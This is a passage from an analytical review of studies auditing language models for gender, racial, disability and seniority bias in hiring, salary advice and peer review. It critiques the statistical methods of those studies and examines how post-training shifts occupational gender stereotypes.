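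The published analysis covers only Llama 3.1, on 89,660 advertisements. Without controls, posts where the model chose the woman paid 3% less than those where it chose the man. After controlling for occupation and Indian state, they paid about 3% more. With further controls for month, required education and experience, contract type, sector and kind of employer, the difference was −0.3%, with a 95% interval from about −1.7% to +1.1%. Llama 3.1's wage gap therefore comes from choosing men more often in better-paid occupations, not for the better-paid posts within an occupation.

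Some of these controls remove differences in seniority, because required experience is a measure of seniority and the US classification often gives managers a different code from the people they manage. The comparison that controls only for occupation and state is therefore the most informative about rank within an occupation, and it is evidence against compounding. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute this result to full-time jobs, for which Llama 3.1 chose the woman more often than for internships and part-time work. However, words about managing and supervising in the advertisements made the model more likely to choose the man, which suggests compounding. Gemma's much larger wage gap could have either source, or both.

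### Salary advice in dollars and in percent

Comparing the same job title at two ranks separates the effect of seniority from that of occupation. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* did this with salary advice. In its prompts, a user says "I am a female" or "I am a male" and asks what salary to request when applying to be a junior or senior specialist in one of five fields in Denver. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered each version 30 times. Other versions gave the user's ethnicity or described the user as an expatriate, migrant or refugee.

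The best-known figures from this work come from one of the researchers' screenshots, published by TNW (2025), and are not in the paper. In them, OpenAI's o3 advised a man to ask for $400,000 and a woman to ask for $280,000, which is 30% less. The applicant was a medical specialist in Denver, according to TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report*. However, o3 was not among the models in the study, and each figure is a single answer. *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a post on the personal blog Birchtree, reports one run of the same prompt in which o3 gave the woman the higher figure. Differences in the study itself were often around 10%, according to *ChatGPT advised women to ask lower salaries than men* (Andrei, 2025).

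The study has all four cells of the two-by-two table in every field, yet it reports no test of whether the gap between women and men differs by rank. It shows the salaries only as plots. A test would also have to choose a scale. Suppose a model advises women to ask for 10% less at both ranks:

| Invented example | Man | Woman | Gap in dollars | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | $70,000 | $63,000 | $7,000 | 10% |
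| Senior | $140,000 | $126,000 | $14,000 | 10% |

The gap doubles in dollars but stays the same in percent, so a wider dollar gap among senior specialists would not by itself show that seniority makes the bias worse in relative terms.

The paper says that bias "tends to compound" when several attributes combine. Its evidence is a comparison between a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee", personas built from the labels with the highest and lowest average salaries, respectively. The man's salary was significantly higher in 35 of 40 comparisons (88%). Among pairs that differed in one attribute, 111 of 400 (28%) showed a significant difference.

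Effects that add together would also produce this increase, since a bigger gap is easier to detect with 30 answers per persona. One could calculate the additive prediction from the study's data by taking the figure for the user with no stated identity, whom the models also advised, and adding the separate effects of being a woman, Hispanic and a refugee.

### Hired more often, offered less

Models can favour women in one decision and men in another, even for the same résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real résumés from many industries, varying only the applicant's name or pronouns. Each model acted as a hiring manager and, in separate prompts, rated the applicant's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire them, or set their total pay. The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and its models,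 such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are old.

Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, and they generally got higher ratings for their qualifications. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money on average. Across all industries combined, the pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar, so a woman would get at least $97,000 where a man got $100,000. The largest gap in any industry was 11 cents, in consulting, from a Mistral model instructed to uphold diversity and fairness.

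This contrast is the effect of gender on two different outcomes, not an interaction between gender and rank. The résumés ranged from entry-level workers to chief executives, so the study could have tested whether the pay gap changes with seniority. But Gerszberg and colleagues removed that information by standardising the pay offers within each résumé before combining them, so that a few highly paid executives would not dominate the average. This is sensible for measuring an overall gap, but it counts a difference of $1,000 at the bottom the same as one of $10,000 at the top. Splitting the résumés by years of experience and comparing the percentage gaps would answer the question.

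### Manager and secretary, doctor and nurse

A Japanese study varied both the candidate's gender and the status of the post. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 women's and 12 men's first names in turn. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored every version from 1 to 10. They scored the finance résumés for both finance manager and secretary, and the healthcare résumés for both doctor and nurse.

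Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. Four of the five models clearly favored women, and Llama 3.3 did not significantly favor either gender. The table gives the gap for each post as an effect size, which is the average difference between a woman's score and the matching man's, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Sector | Higher-status post | Lower-status post | Change with status |
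|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Manager, 0.207 | Secretary, 0.264 | −0.057 |
| Healthcare | Doctor, 0.220 | Nurse, 0.171 | +0.049 |

The preference for women is weaker for the manager than for the secretary, as role congruity theory predicts, but stronger for the doctor than for the nurse. Neither change with seniority is distinguishable from chance. The margin of error for each is roughly 0.065, based on about 1,800 pairs of scores per job, and is larger if repeated scores of the same résumé tend to agree. The two changes nearly cancel out, averaging −0.004.

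This is the best evidence in any of the hiring studies that the gender gap does not depend much on the status of the post. The changes are about 0.04 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Stereotypes about occupations do not explain the pattern either, since secretary and nurse, both jobs that people associate with women, have the highest and lowest values in the table. However, the result comes from only two pairs of posts. The jobs in each pair also differ in more than rank, as the manager and the assistant do in the pronoun test, so an opposite effect of occupation could hide a real effect of rank.

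### An author's standing in peer review

Audits of models as peer reviewers can vary the author's career stage while keeping the paper the same. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had accepted. They changed one fact about the author at a time and counted how often the rating went up or down.

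Seniority had a large effect on ratings. In the smaller models, a senior principal investigator got a higher rating than an undergraduate for roughly 6 to 15% of papers. In GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, QwQ and Mistral Small, the figure exceeded 25 to 45% for accepted papers. The undergraduate seldom got the higher rating. But the researchers kept the name fixed when they changed the career stage. They did not vary gender and seniority together, so the results cannot show whether a woman gains less than a man from being senior.

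They did test gender at two universities, MIT and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, so we can check whether the effect of gender depends on prestige. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that one side won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over accepted and rejected papers. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The first column compares eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones.

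| Model | Lead of higher-ranked universities | Women's lead at MIT | Women's lead at Gondar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 18.6 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 12.6 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Small | 9.2 | +0.7 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

University rank matters more than gender in all five of these models. Relative to men, women do better at Gondar than at MIT in five of the nine models and worse in four, and the average change is only 0.1 points. Individual models, such as Mistral Small, may have an interaction between gender and university rank, but its direction is not consistent across models.

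Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that whole-number ratings hide a stronger bias, so they also calculated a "soft" rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one. When Ministral rates accepted papers, the higher-ranked university wins 4.3% of comparisons and loses 1.5% on whole-number ratings, but wins 68.6% and loses 26.6% on soft ratings. The ratio of wins to losses is about the same, at 2.9 for whole-number ratings and 2.6 for soft ones. Soft ratings mainly break ties, and a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win, so the rise from 4.3% to 68.6% does not mean that the bias is many times larger.

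The other audit, *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), directly tested gender and prestige together. GPT-4o mini reviewed ten published papers under 40 invented names. Each name was paired with Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities, and each pairing was reviewed 50 times per paper, for 80,000 reviews in total. A little-known university lowered a paper's quality score by 0.6% and raised the rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. Gender had no detectable effect on either outcome when averaged over universities.

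The average conceals opposite effects. The rejection rates below are reconstructed from the study's published estimates.

| University | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious | 6.9% | 5.9% | −1.0 points |
| Little-known | 6.7% | 7.3% | +0.6 points |

A little-known university raises women's rejection rate by more than a point and barely changes men's. The interaction is 1.6 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and remains significant after a correction for the 20 interactions the researchers tested. Quality scores show the same pattern, with an interaction of −0.6%. The gender gap reverses, as it does in ChatGPT's résumé scores by age, but neither of the two gaps is significant by itself after correction.

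This result may not generalise far, because it probably depends on three papers. Changing the author's identity barely affected the rejection rate for the four papers in the physical sciences and the three in the social sciences, so nearly all of the interaction must come from the three in biology. The study's standard errors account for variation between names but not between papers. In the other audit, the same model, GPT-4o mini, did not disadvantage women at the less prestigious university. The two audits used different universities, names and papers, so both results can be right, but the second does not support the first.

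Howell and colleagues did not vary the authors' career stage, but in a separate exercise they had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 31% of the women and 55% of the men. Among full-time US academics, 41% of women and 54% of men have tenure. The odds ratio between gender and tenure is 2.7 in the CVs and 1.7 in reality, which suggests that the model exaggerates the link. But the study's regression on the same CVs gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. Controlling for the other randomised attributes should not lower the ratio that much, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong, and the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

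### Why some audits favour women and others men

The results differ partly because the models differ. Given the same advertisements and question, Qwen chose the woman 18% of the time and Gemma 93%, averaged over both name orders. The prompt can also reverse a single model's preference. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 11% of posts when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to act like a distrustful, selfish person, and for 95% when they told it to act like an imaginative, open one.

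The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, models also marked users' answers to test questions. Wherever women and men got significantly different treatment, the model accepted the woman's answers more often, even when they were wrong. Yet the salary advice tended to favour men, as the pay offers did in Gerszberg and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that rating someone involves judging what they deserve, while advising on pay involves predicting what the market will give, and models learn from text describing a market in which women earn less. However, learning about that gap does not necessarily make a model advise women to ask for less. When Birchtree asked o3 to explain its figure, the model mentioned the pay gap among doctors and suggested that a woman open with a higher request to offset it.

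The answer format affects the size of a gap more than its direction. In the Japanese study, a woman's lead of 0.16 points out of 10 would rarely decide who gets a job if the candidates also differ in quality. But when a model must choose between two otherwise identical candidates, a slight preference can determine nearly every answer, as in the pronoun test.

A forced choice can exaggerate an interaction with rank in the same way. Suppose a model gives "Ms. X" a probability of 52% for junior posts and 48% for senior ones. If it always returns the more probable answer, it will call the woman for every junior post and for no senior one, although the probability differs by only four percentage points. Recording the probabilities as well as the answers, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did, lets researchers tell a small shift from a large one.

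## Race, disability and gender in hiring decisions

Few hiring audits test gender in combination with rank, but many test it with race or disability. Their results conflict on whether such attributes interact. One large audit found a clear interaction between race and gender, while another found none, with a small margin of error. Other audits report large gaps for combined groups but don't subtract the effect of each attribute alone, so they can't show whether the attributes interact.

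### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Each résumé combined education, work history and skills drawn at random from real résumés with a name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Because the qualifications were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' average scores should come from the names. The table gives the scores relative to white men.

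| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | **+0.459** |

GPT-3.5 scored Black women highest of the four groups. The separate effects of being a woman (+0.223) and being Black (−0.303) would together put them 0.080 points below white men, but the interaction adds 0.459 points in their favour. This is not a double penalty, which would require one penalty for being a woman and another for being Black, because GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men.

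The same number can also be read as an extra penalty for Black men. Based on the other three groups' scores, their predicted score is +0.156, but their actual score is 0.459 points lower. The arithmetic is the same whether the model favours Black women in particular or penalises Black men in particular.

An and colleagues do not test the interaction, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The differences between white men and each of the other three groups all have p-values below 0.001, so their standard errors are below about 0.07. If the four groups are about equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is below 0.10, and the estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. The effect of race also has opposite signs for men and women, so the interaction does not depend on the choice of scale. An audit of race alone would have missed most of this pattern, because Black applicants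 scored only 0.074 points lower on average than white applicants.

If an employer accepted every applicant who scored at least 80, about 35% would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) is the researchers' summary of the later version in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. That version covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men. The summary gives each group's scores only for GPT-3.5.

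Another audit of GPT-3.5 found the opposite gender bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to offer applicants a phone interview for about 6,000 entry-level posts. GPT-3.5 favored men over women by 1.9 percentage points and white applicants over Black applicants by 2.1 points. If these effects add, a Black woman's interview rate would be 4 points below a white man's, a double penalty that An and colleagues did not find. The results may differ because An and colleagues asked for a score instead of a yes or no. OpenAI also released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the two teams may have tested different ones.

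Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women and Black applicants, while GPT-5.4 mini showed no gender or racial preference. The study crossed race and gender but does not report whether the two interact. Models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women, but this correlation compares separate race and gender effects across models, so it does not show how any one model treats a Black woman.

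### Identities stated outright

The most precise test found that the effects of gender, race and disability are additive. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status near the top of the résumé. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications, across 177 occupations. A regression separated the effects of identity from those of qualifications. Across 20 assistants, its estimates imply that with equal qualifications the models would choose a woman over a man about 53 times in 100, a Black applicant over a white one 52 times, and a disabled applicant over a non-disabled one 48 times.

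| Term | Change in log odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.131 | 0.107 to 0.154 |
| Black | +0.093 | 0.071 to 0.114 |
| Disabled | −0.057 | −0.079 to −0.035 |
| Woman × Black | −0.017 | −0.040 to 0.007 |
| Woman × disabled | −0.007 | −0.033 to 0.019 |
| Black × disabled | −0.011 | −0.036 to 0.014 |

None of the three interactions is distinguishable from zero, and the intervals make a large one unlikely. The acceptance rates reported by An and colleagues imply an interaction between gender and race of about +0.08 in log odds, well outside the interval here. The comparison is rough because passing a threshold and being chosen over another résumé are different outcomes, but a lack of data alone does not explain the disagreement.

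The difference between the audits' results could come from how each audit signalled identity. In the earlier test of words for poverty, the effects of gender and race also added up when the sentences stated them as labels, but compounded somewhat when names signalled them. A name can suggest class and age as well as race and gender, and those associations may differ between Black women's and Black men's names. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed. In addition, Wang and colleagues pooled 20 models, so interactions that run in opposite directions in different models would cancel out.

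Their data also allow a test of whether gender and seniority interact. Each additional year of work experience raised an applicant's log odds by 0.513, and by a further 0.021 for women. Women's advantage grew by about 0.10 over five years, which is nearly as large as their average advantage. The invented applicants with longer careers also had more senior job titles, so the estimate combines the effects of experience and rank. This result and the finding that women's advantage was larger in better-paid occupations both suggest that the biases do not compound.

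For disabled applicants, the interaction with experience had the opposite sign. Each year of experience was worth 0.008 less to them, so their disadvantage grew with seniority. The effect is small, but it fits the definition of compounding.

### The wording of the advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements. Both advertisements in a pair had the same job title, but one welcomed applicants of all backgrounds and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can signal that outsiders are unwelcome. Six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave ratings from 1 to 10 in two roles. As a recruiter, each model rated how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. As a job seeker with a stated identity, it rated its own interest in the job.

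| Role | Wording | White | Black | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | +1.29 |
| Recruiter | Exclusionary | 6.16 | 6.25 | +0.09 |
| Job seeker | Inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | +0.37 |
| Job seeker | Exclusionary | 7.42 | 6.88 | −0.54 |

Race and wording interact in both roles. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the recruiter result as a penalty for candidates who are not white, but Black candidates still scored slightly above white ones under the exclusionary wording. Their lead was large under the inclusive wording. They fell behind white candidates only in the job-seeker role.

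Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested race and gender together using the job-seeker role. Under exclusionary wording, Black women (6.80) and Black men (6.78) had the lowest interest scores of the eight groups. To test directly for an interaction, they subtracted the man's score from the woman's for every model and advertisement, then tested whether these differences varied by race. They found no significant interaction under either inclusive wording (p = 0.62) or exclusionary wording (p = 0.21).

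Kitahara and Yamaguchi contrast this with An and colleagues' result and with an earlier audit in which Black men did worst, described in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). They suggest that wording chosen for its racial overtones may have left gender with little effect. The test was also too coarse to settle the question. An and colleagues' interaction of 0.459 points out of 100 corresponds to about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 10, whereas Kitahara and Yamaguchi treat gender gaps of up to 0.16 points as negligible.

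In another experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied gender and the type of post. They wrote 20 advertisements in agentic language ("dominant", "decisive"), with titles such as regional director, and 20 in communal language ("supportive", "warm"), with titles such as receptionist. In the recruiter role, the models scored women 0.42 points above men for the communal posts and 0.13 below them for the agentic ones. Role congruity theory predicts this reversal. They tested the change for each gender separately, not the difference between the changes, but their p-values suggest that this difference is two to three standard errors from zero. Rank does not seem to be the cause. When the models were given only the titles, neither gender's scores changed detectably, and when they were given only the descriptions, most of the effect remained.

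### The risk of many small comparisons

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms with matched, invented résumés. Some platforms penalised applicants for any sign of race or gender in their résumés. On others, the pattern changed with the job and the applicant's identity.

Differences in bias between platforms may be real, since the platforms run different models, but chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose an auditor compares three groups with white men, for two jobs, on eight platforms, making 48 comparisons. If no platform is biased, two or three comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level on average, and the probability of at least one is 91% if the comparisons are independent. These false results are equally likely to favour or harm a group, so one platform may seem to favour Black women for one job while another seems to penalise them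 for the other.

In a small audit, only an unusually large estimate reaches statistical significance, so significant results are likely to be exaggerated. Interactions are especially vulnerable to this because, with four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap between women and men. An audit therefore needs four times as many résumés to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall gap.

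The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested the racial gap in 14 models, so their threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0036. Two gaps were then no longer significant, those of Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041). Both favour Black applicants, as do the gaps in most of the newer models, so they may still be real. The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. Repeating the audit with new résumés would be more informative.

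Webster also found that several platforms that looked fairly unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A program that gives almost everyone the same score will show no gender gap, racial gap or interaction. Auditors who find none of these should also check that the program can recognise a good candidate.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States often measure group differences with an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination, and the employer may have to show that its selection method is relevant to the job.

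Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, calculated impact ratios for nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs. They counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above the model's median. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its product performed best in their comparison. The table shows some of the results for Llama 4 Maverick. The ratios, in brackets, are relative to Asian men, who had the highest selection rate.

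| | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.6% (1.000) | 53.9% (0.810) |
| Women | 62.2% (0.935) | 49.5% (0.744) |

Asian women and Black men pass the four-fifths rule, but Black women fail it. Women's rate is 4.4 points below men's in both racial groups, so the interaction between race and gender is zero in percentage points, and Black women fall below the threshold only because the race and gender gaps add together.

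Two groups can each pass the four-fifths rule while people who belong to both fail it. This happens when two modest gaps combine to exceed 20%. If each group has a ratio of 0.89, both pass comfortably, but people who belong to both would have a ratio of 0.78 if the shortfalls add, or 0.79 if the ratios multiply. Like the single-attribute criterion, the rule can flag a combination even when the attributes don't interact.

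Anzenberg and colleagues report that all nine models fail the rule when groups are defined by both race and gender, with ratios as low as 0.603. Multiplying each model's lowest ratio for gender by its lowest ratio for race gives a rough prediction for the combined groups. The actual ratio is below this prediction in four models and above it in five, always by less than 0.07. The published margins of error for individual ratios are often larger than these differences. Splitting seven racial groups by gender also creates 14 smaller groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 14 noisy rates tends to be wider than among seven by chance alone.

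The rule can also miss an interaction. In An and colleagues' audit, about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would pass with a pass mark of 80. The ratio of these rates is 0.91, well above the threshold, even though race and gender clearly interact in the scores.

The two audits also measure different things. An and colleagues changed only the names on random résumés. Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names from real ones, so the models never saw an applicant's stated race or gender. The gaps they found must come from what remained in the résumés, which could include real differences in experience and wording that the models associate with a group. These gaps show unequal outcomes, which the four-fifths rule tests for, but they don't show that a model would score the same résumé differently for a Black woman.

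### Disability, gender and caste in hiring conversations

A model can also write demeaningly about an applicant, whatever it decides. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an applicant for a job as a teacher or software engineer. The prompts named three disabilities (blindness, cerebral palsy and autism), and some applicant profiles added a gender, nationality or caste.

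The researchers then used a language model, which they had checked against expert judgements, to look for eight kinds of harm. One is tokenism, valuing applicants mainly as representatives of a group. Another is "inspiration porn", disability scholars' term for praising people as inspiring simply because they belong to a marginalised group. Harms like these rose by 10 to 51% when the disabled applicant also had a marginalised gender and caste.

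Phutane and colleagues describe the harms as compounding, but the increase only shows that gender and caste matter among disabled applicants. To show compounding, it would have to be larger than the increase for the same genders and castes without a disability. These invented rates of tokenism illustrate the difference:

| Applicant | Brahmin man | Dalit woman | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
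| Without a disability, if the effects add | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Without a disability, if they compound | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The first row is the same in both cases, so comparing disabled applicants with each other cannot distinguish the two cases. This would be true even if the increase were much smaller for disabled men from a high caste, because the comparison would still include only disabled applicants.

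The choice of harm also affects whether compounding can be detected. At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants, so a measure that only records whether any harm occurred could not rise enough to reveal compounding. Tokenism, by definition, requires a marginalised group for the applicant to represent. It should therefore be rare for a Brahmin man without a disability, and percentage increases from such a low starting point can be very large.

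Part of the missing comparison may already exist. Eight of the 47 profiles combine disability with caste, but three disabilities and two castes make only six combinations. The other two profiles are probably a Dalit and a Brahmin without a disability, which would be enough to test whether caste and disability interact. The nine profiles that combine disability with gender cover three disabilities and three genders, so none is without a disability. Six new profiles without a disability, one for each gender in each caste, would fill the gap and would require 360 more conversations.

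## From pretrained model to assistant: what later training changes

GPT-2 wrote mostly about men, yet most assistants in the hiring audits favoured women. Studies that compare base models with the assistants made from them suggest that post-training explains part of the difference. After post-training, models write about women more often, but their carpenters are still mostly male and their secretaries mostly female. Much less is known about how post-training affects combinations of traits. In one hiring study, interactions between race and gender shrank on average after post-training, and those between gender and age stayed close to zero. No published study appears to test whether post-training changes an interaction between gender and rank.

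A general correction for gender can leave the interaction between gender and seniority unchanged. In the invented example of compounding, a model gave a top rating to 40% of junior women, 60% of junior men, 10% of senior women and 40% of senior men. Suppose training adds 25 points for women at both ranks. Junior women then lead junior men by 5 points, and senior women trail senior men by 5. The average gender gap is zero, so the model would pass an audit of gender alone, but the interaction is still −10 points.

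### Four stages of one model

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through its training. They chose OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage.

The model's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then shows it pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

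The base model and the three later checkpoints together wrote 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it open for the other half. Where it was left open, another language model read the story and labelled the worker female, male or neither. This labelling was correct for 90.5% of the stories where the prompt had stated the gender.

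| Checkpoint after | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Most of the increase comes at the first stage, when the prompt also changes. The base model got a description ending in the opening words of a story, while the later checkpoints got an instruction to write one. The figure of 2.31 therefore combines the effects of training and wording. The later increases do not have this problem, but they are small compared with the uncertainty, and the study does not test whether consecutive stages differ.

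OLMo 3's base model also differs from GPT-2. In nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers picked their 15, it already assumed a higher share of women than the US workforce has. The prompt may have contributed, since it mentions filling in missing details such as gender.

The fine-tuning data do not obviously explain the shift. They contain 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male words, a female surplus of 7.7%. When one of the 15 occupations appears in the data, the worker is usually a man. Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the preference pairs used in the next stage.

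*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined the pairs of preferred and rejected answers for an older OLMo model, which also wrote about women more often after post-training. Both sets of answers leaned male, but the rejected ones did so more (an average imbalance of 20.4%, against 12.8% for the preferred ones). Preference training teaches a model the difference between the two, so mostly male data can still push it towards writing about women. This can't explain the jump at the fine-tuning stage, which uses no rejected answers.

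### More women, in the same order

Multiplying the odds of a female character by the same number in every job changes the percentages but not the odds ratios between jobs. The starting shares below are invented, and the second column shows the shares after multiplying the odds by 3.14, OLMo 3's final figure.

| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 80% | 93% |
| Engineer | 20% | 44% |
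| Carpenter | 2% | 6% |

The ranking of the jobs stays the same, but the gap between secretaries and engineers narrows from 60 points to 49, and the gap between engineers and carpenters widens from 18 to 38.

Gadhia and colleagues' regression assumes this kind of shift because it gives each training stage one effect for all occupations, so it can't test whether stereotypes persisted. The evidence that they did comes from the plotted shares for each job, where the most male-dominated occupations remain the least likely to get a female character.

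In the older OLMo model, Thaler and colleagues measured how far the share of women in a job was from 50%. Between the base model and the final assistant, the average distance fell from 35 points to 15 for management jobs and rose from 12 to 31 for lower-status administrative support jobs. A general shift towards women would produce both changes, because it would bring managers closer to equal numbers and make office staff more female. The base model and the assistants had different prompts here too.

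Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the pattern in ten assistants, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each assistant wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men were in only 5. But when the researchers ranked the occupations by their share of male main characters, the order resembled people's ratings of how male each occupation is.

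They also report that this order matches the ratings better than it matches US labour statistics. This holds for all ten models, but the differences are modest. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o put 78% of job pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the statistics. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has the largest difference, the figures are 73% and 67%. The statistics are harder to match because they merge some jobs that the ratings keep separate, such as writer and author.

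Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training because GPT-2 XL, a base model, made 82% of its main characters men. GPT-2 wrote about a similar share of men after plain prompts about senators and professors. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so the OLMo comparisons are better evidence.

### University education as a measure of status

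Of the attributes in the OLMo 3 study, education is the closest to seniority. When the prompt left gender open, a university degree doubled the odds of a female character (an odds ratio of 2.03). GPT-2, by contrast, linked women with junior posts. The OLMo 3 result may reflect that women earn more than half of American degrees, but the study compares its results with real shares by occupation, not by education.

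Education also affected how the stories described people. Gadhia and colleagues scored each story for sentiment (how positive its sentences are) and regard (how favourably it presents the person). With gender stated, a degree raised sentiment by 0.48 standard deviations and regard by 0.54. In the base model, the gender difference in regard was 0.20.

The paper reports these as additive effects. None of its equations or results tables includes a term for gender and education together, so it does not show whether a degree improves the portrayal of a woman as much as that of a man. The stories cover every combination of gender and education, so they could be used to test this. The margin of error for education's effect on regard is about 0.07, which implies about 0.14 for the interaction. The data would therefore be enough to detect an interaction about a quarter as large as education's effect.

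The study estimates interactions between gender and training stage. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between stories about women and stories about men when the prompt stated the gender. These differences were calculated from the published coefficients.

| Women minus men | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
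| Variety of content | +0.23 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Sentiment | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Regard | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |

Stories about women start out more varied than stories about men and end up less varied. Sentiment falls for both, but less for stories about women. Nearly all the change in variety and sentiment again comes at the step where the prompt changes.

When the model chose the gender itself, the loss of variety did not appear and sentiment changed in the opposite direction. Stories about women went from 0.18 standard deviations more positive than stories about men in the base model to about 0.23 less positive after reinforcement learning.

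Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, offer an explanation that fits this contrast. They gave eleven base and instruction-tuned models short descriptions of people and asked for judgements, such as how likely the model would be to hire the person. The tuned models judged marginalised groups more favourably, especially on gender and race. Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming such a group triggers the socially desirable answers a model learned in post-training. That trigger is absent when a model has to infer or invent the gender.

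The paper's hiring descriptions vary gender, race and education at once, and both models and about 500 Americans rated them. The paper describes regressions that estimate a separate effect for each attribute, as in the OLMo 3 study, but the same ratings could show whether people and models give education less weight when the applicant is a woman.

### Hiring decisions before and after

Bone and colleagues give the only direct comparison of interactions before and after post-training, using ten open models from ten developers. Every prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to name the one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and an age below 35 or above 45, but kept the skills, degree and job title the same. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices.

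The table averages the size of each interaction over the ten models, ignoring its direction. The averages come from coefficients rounded to whole percentage points, so small differences between them mean little.

| Interaction | Average size, base | Average size, post-trained | Significant models, base | Significant models, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and woman | 3.4 points | 1.6 points | 6 | 5 |
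| Black and older | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
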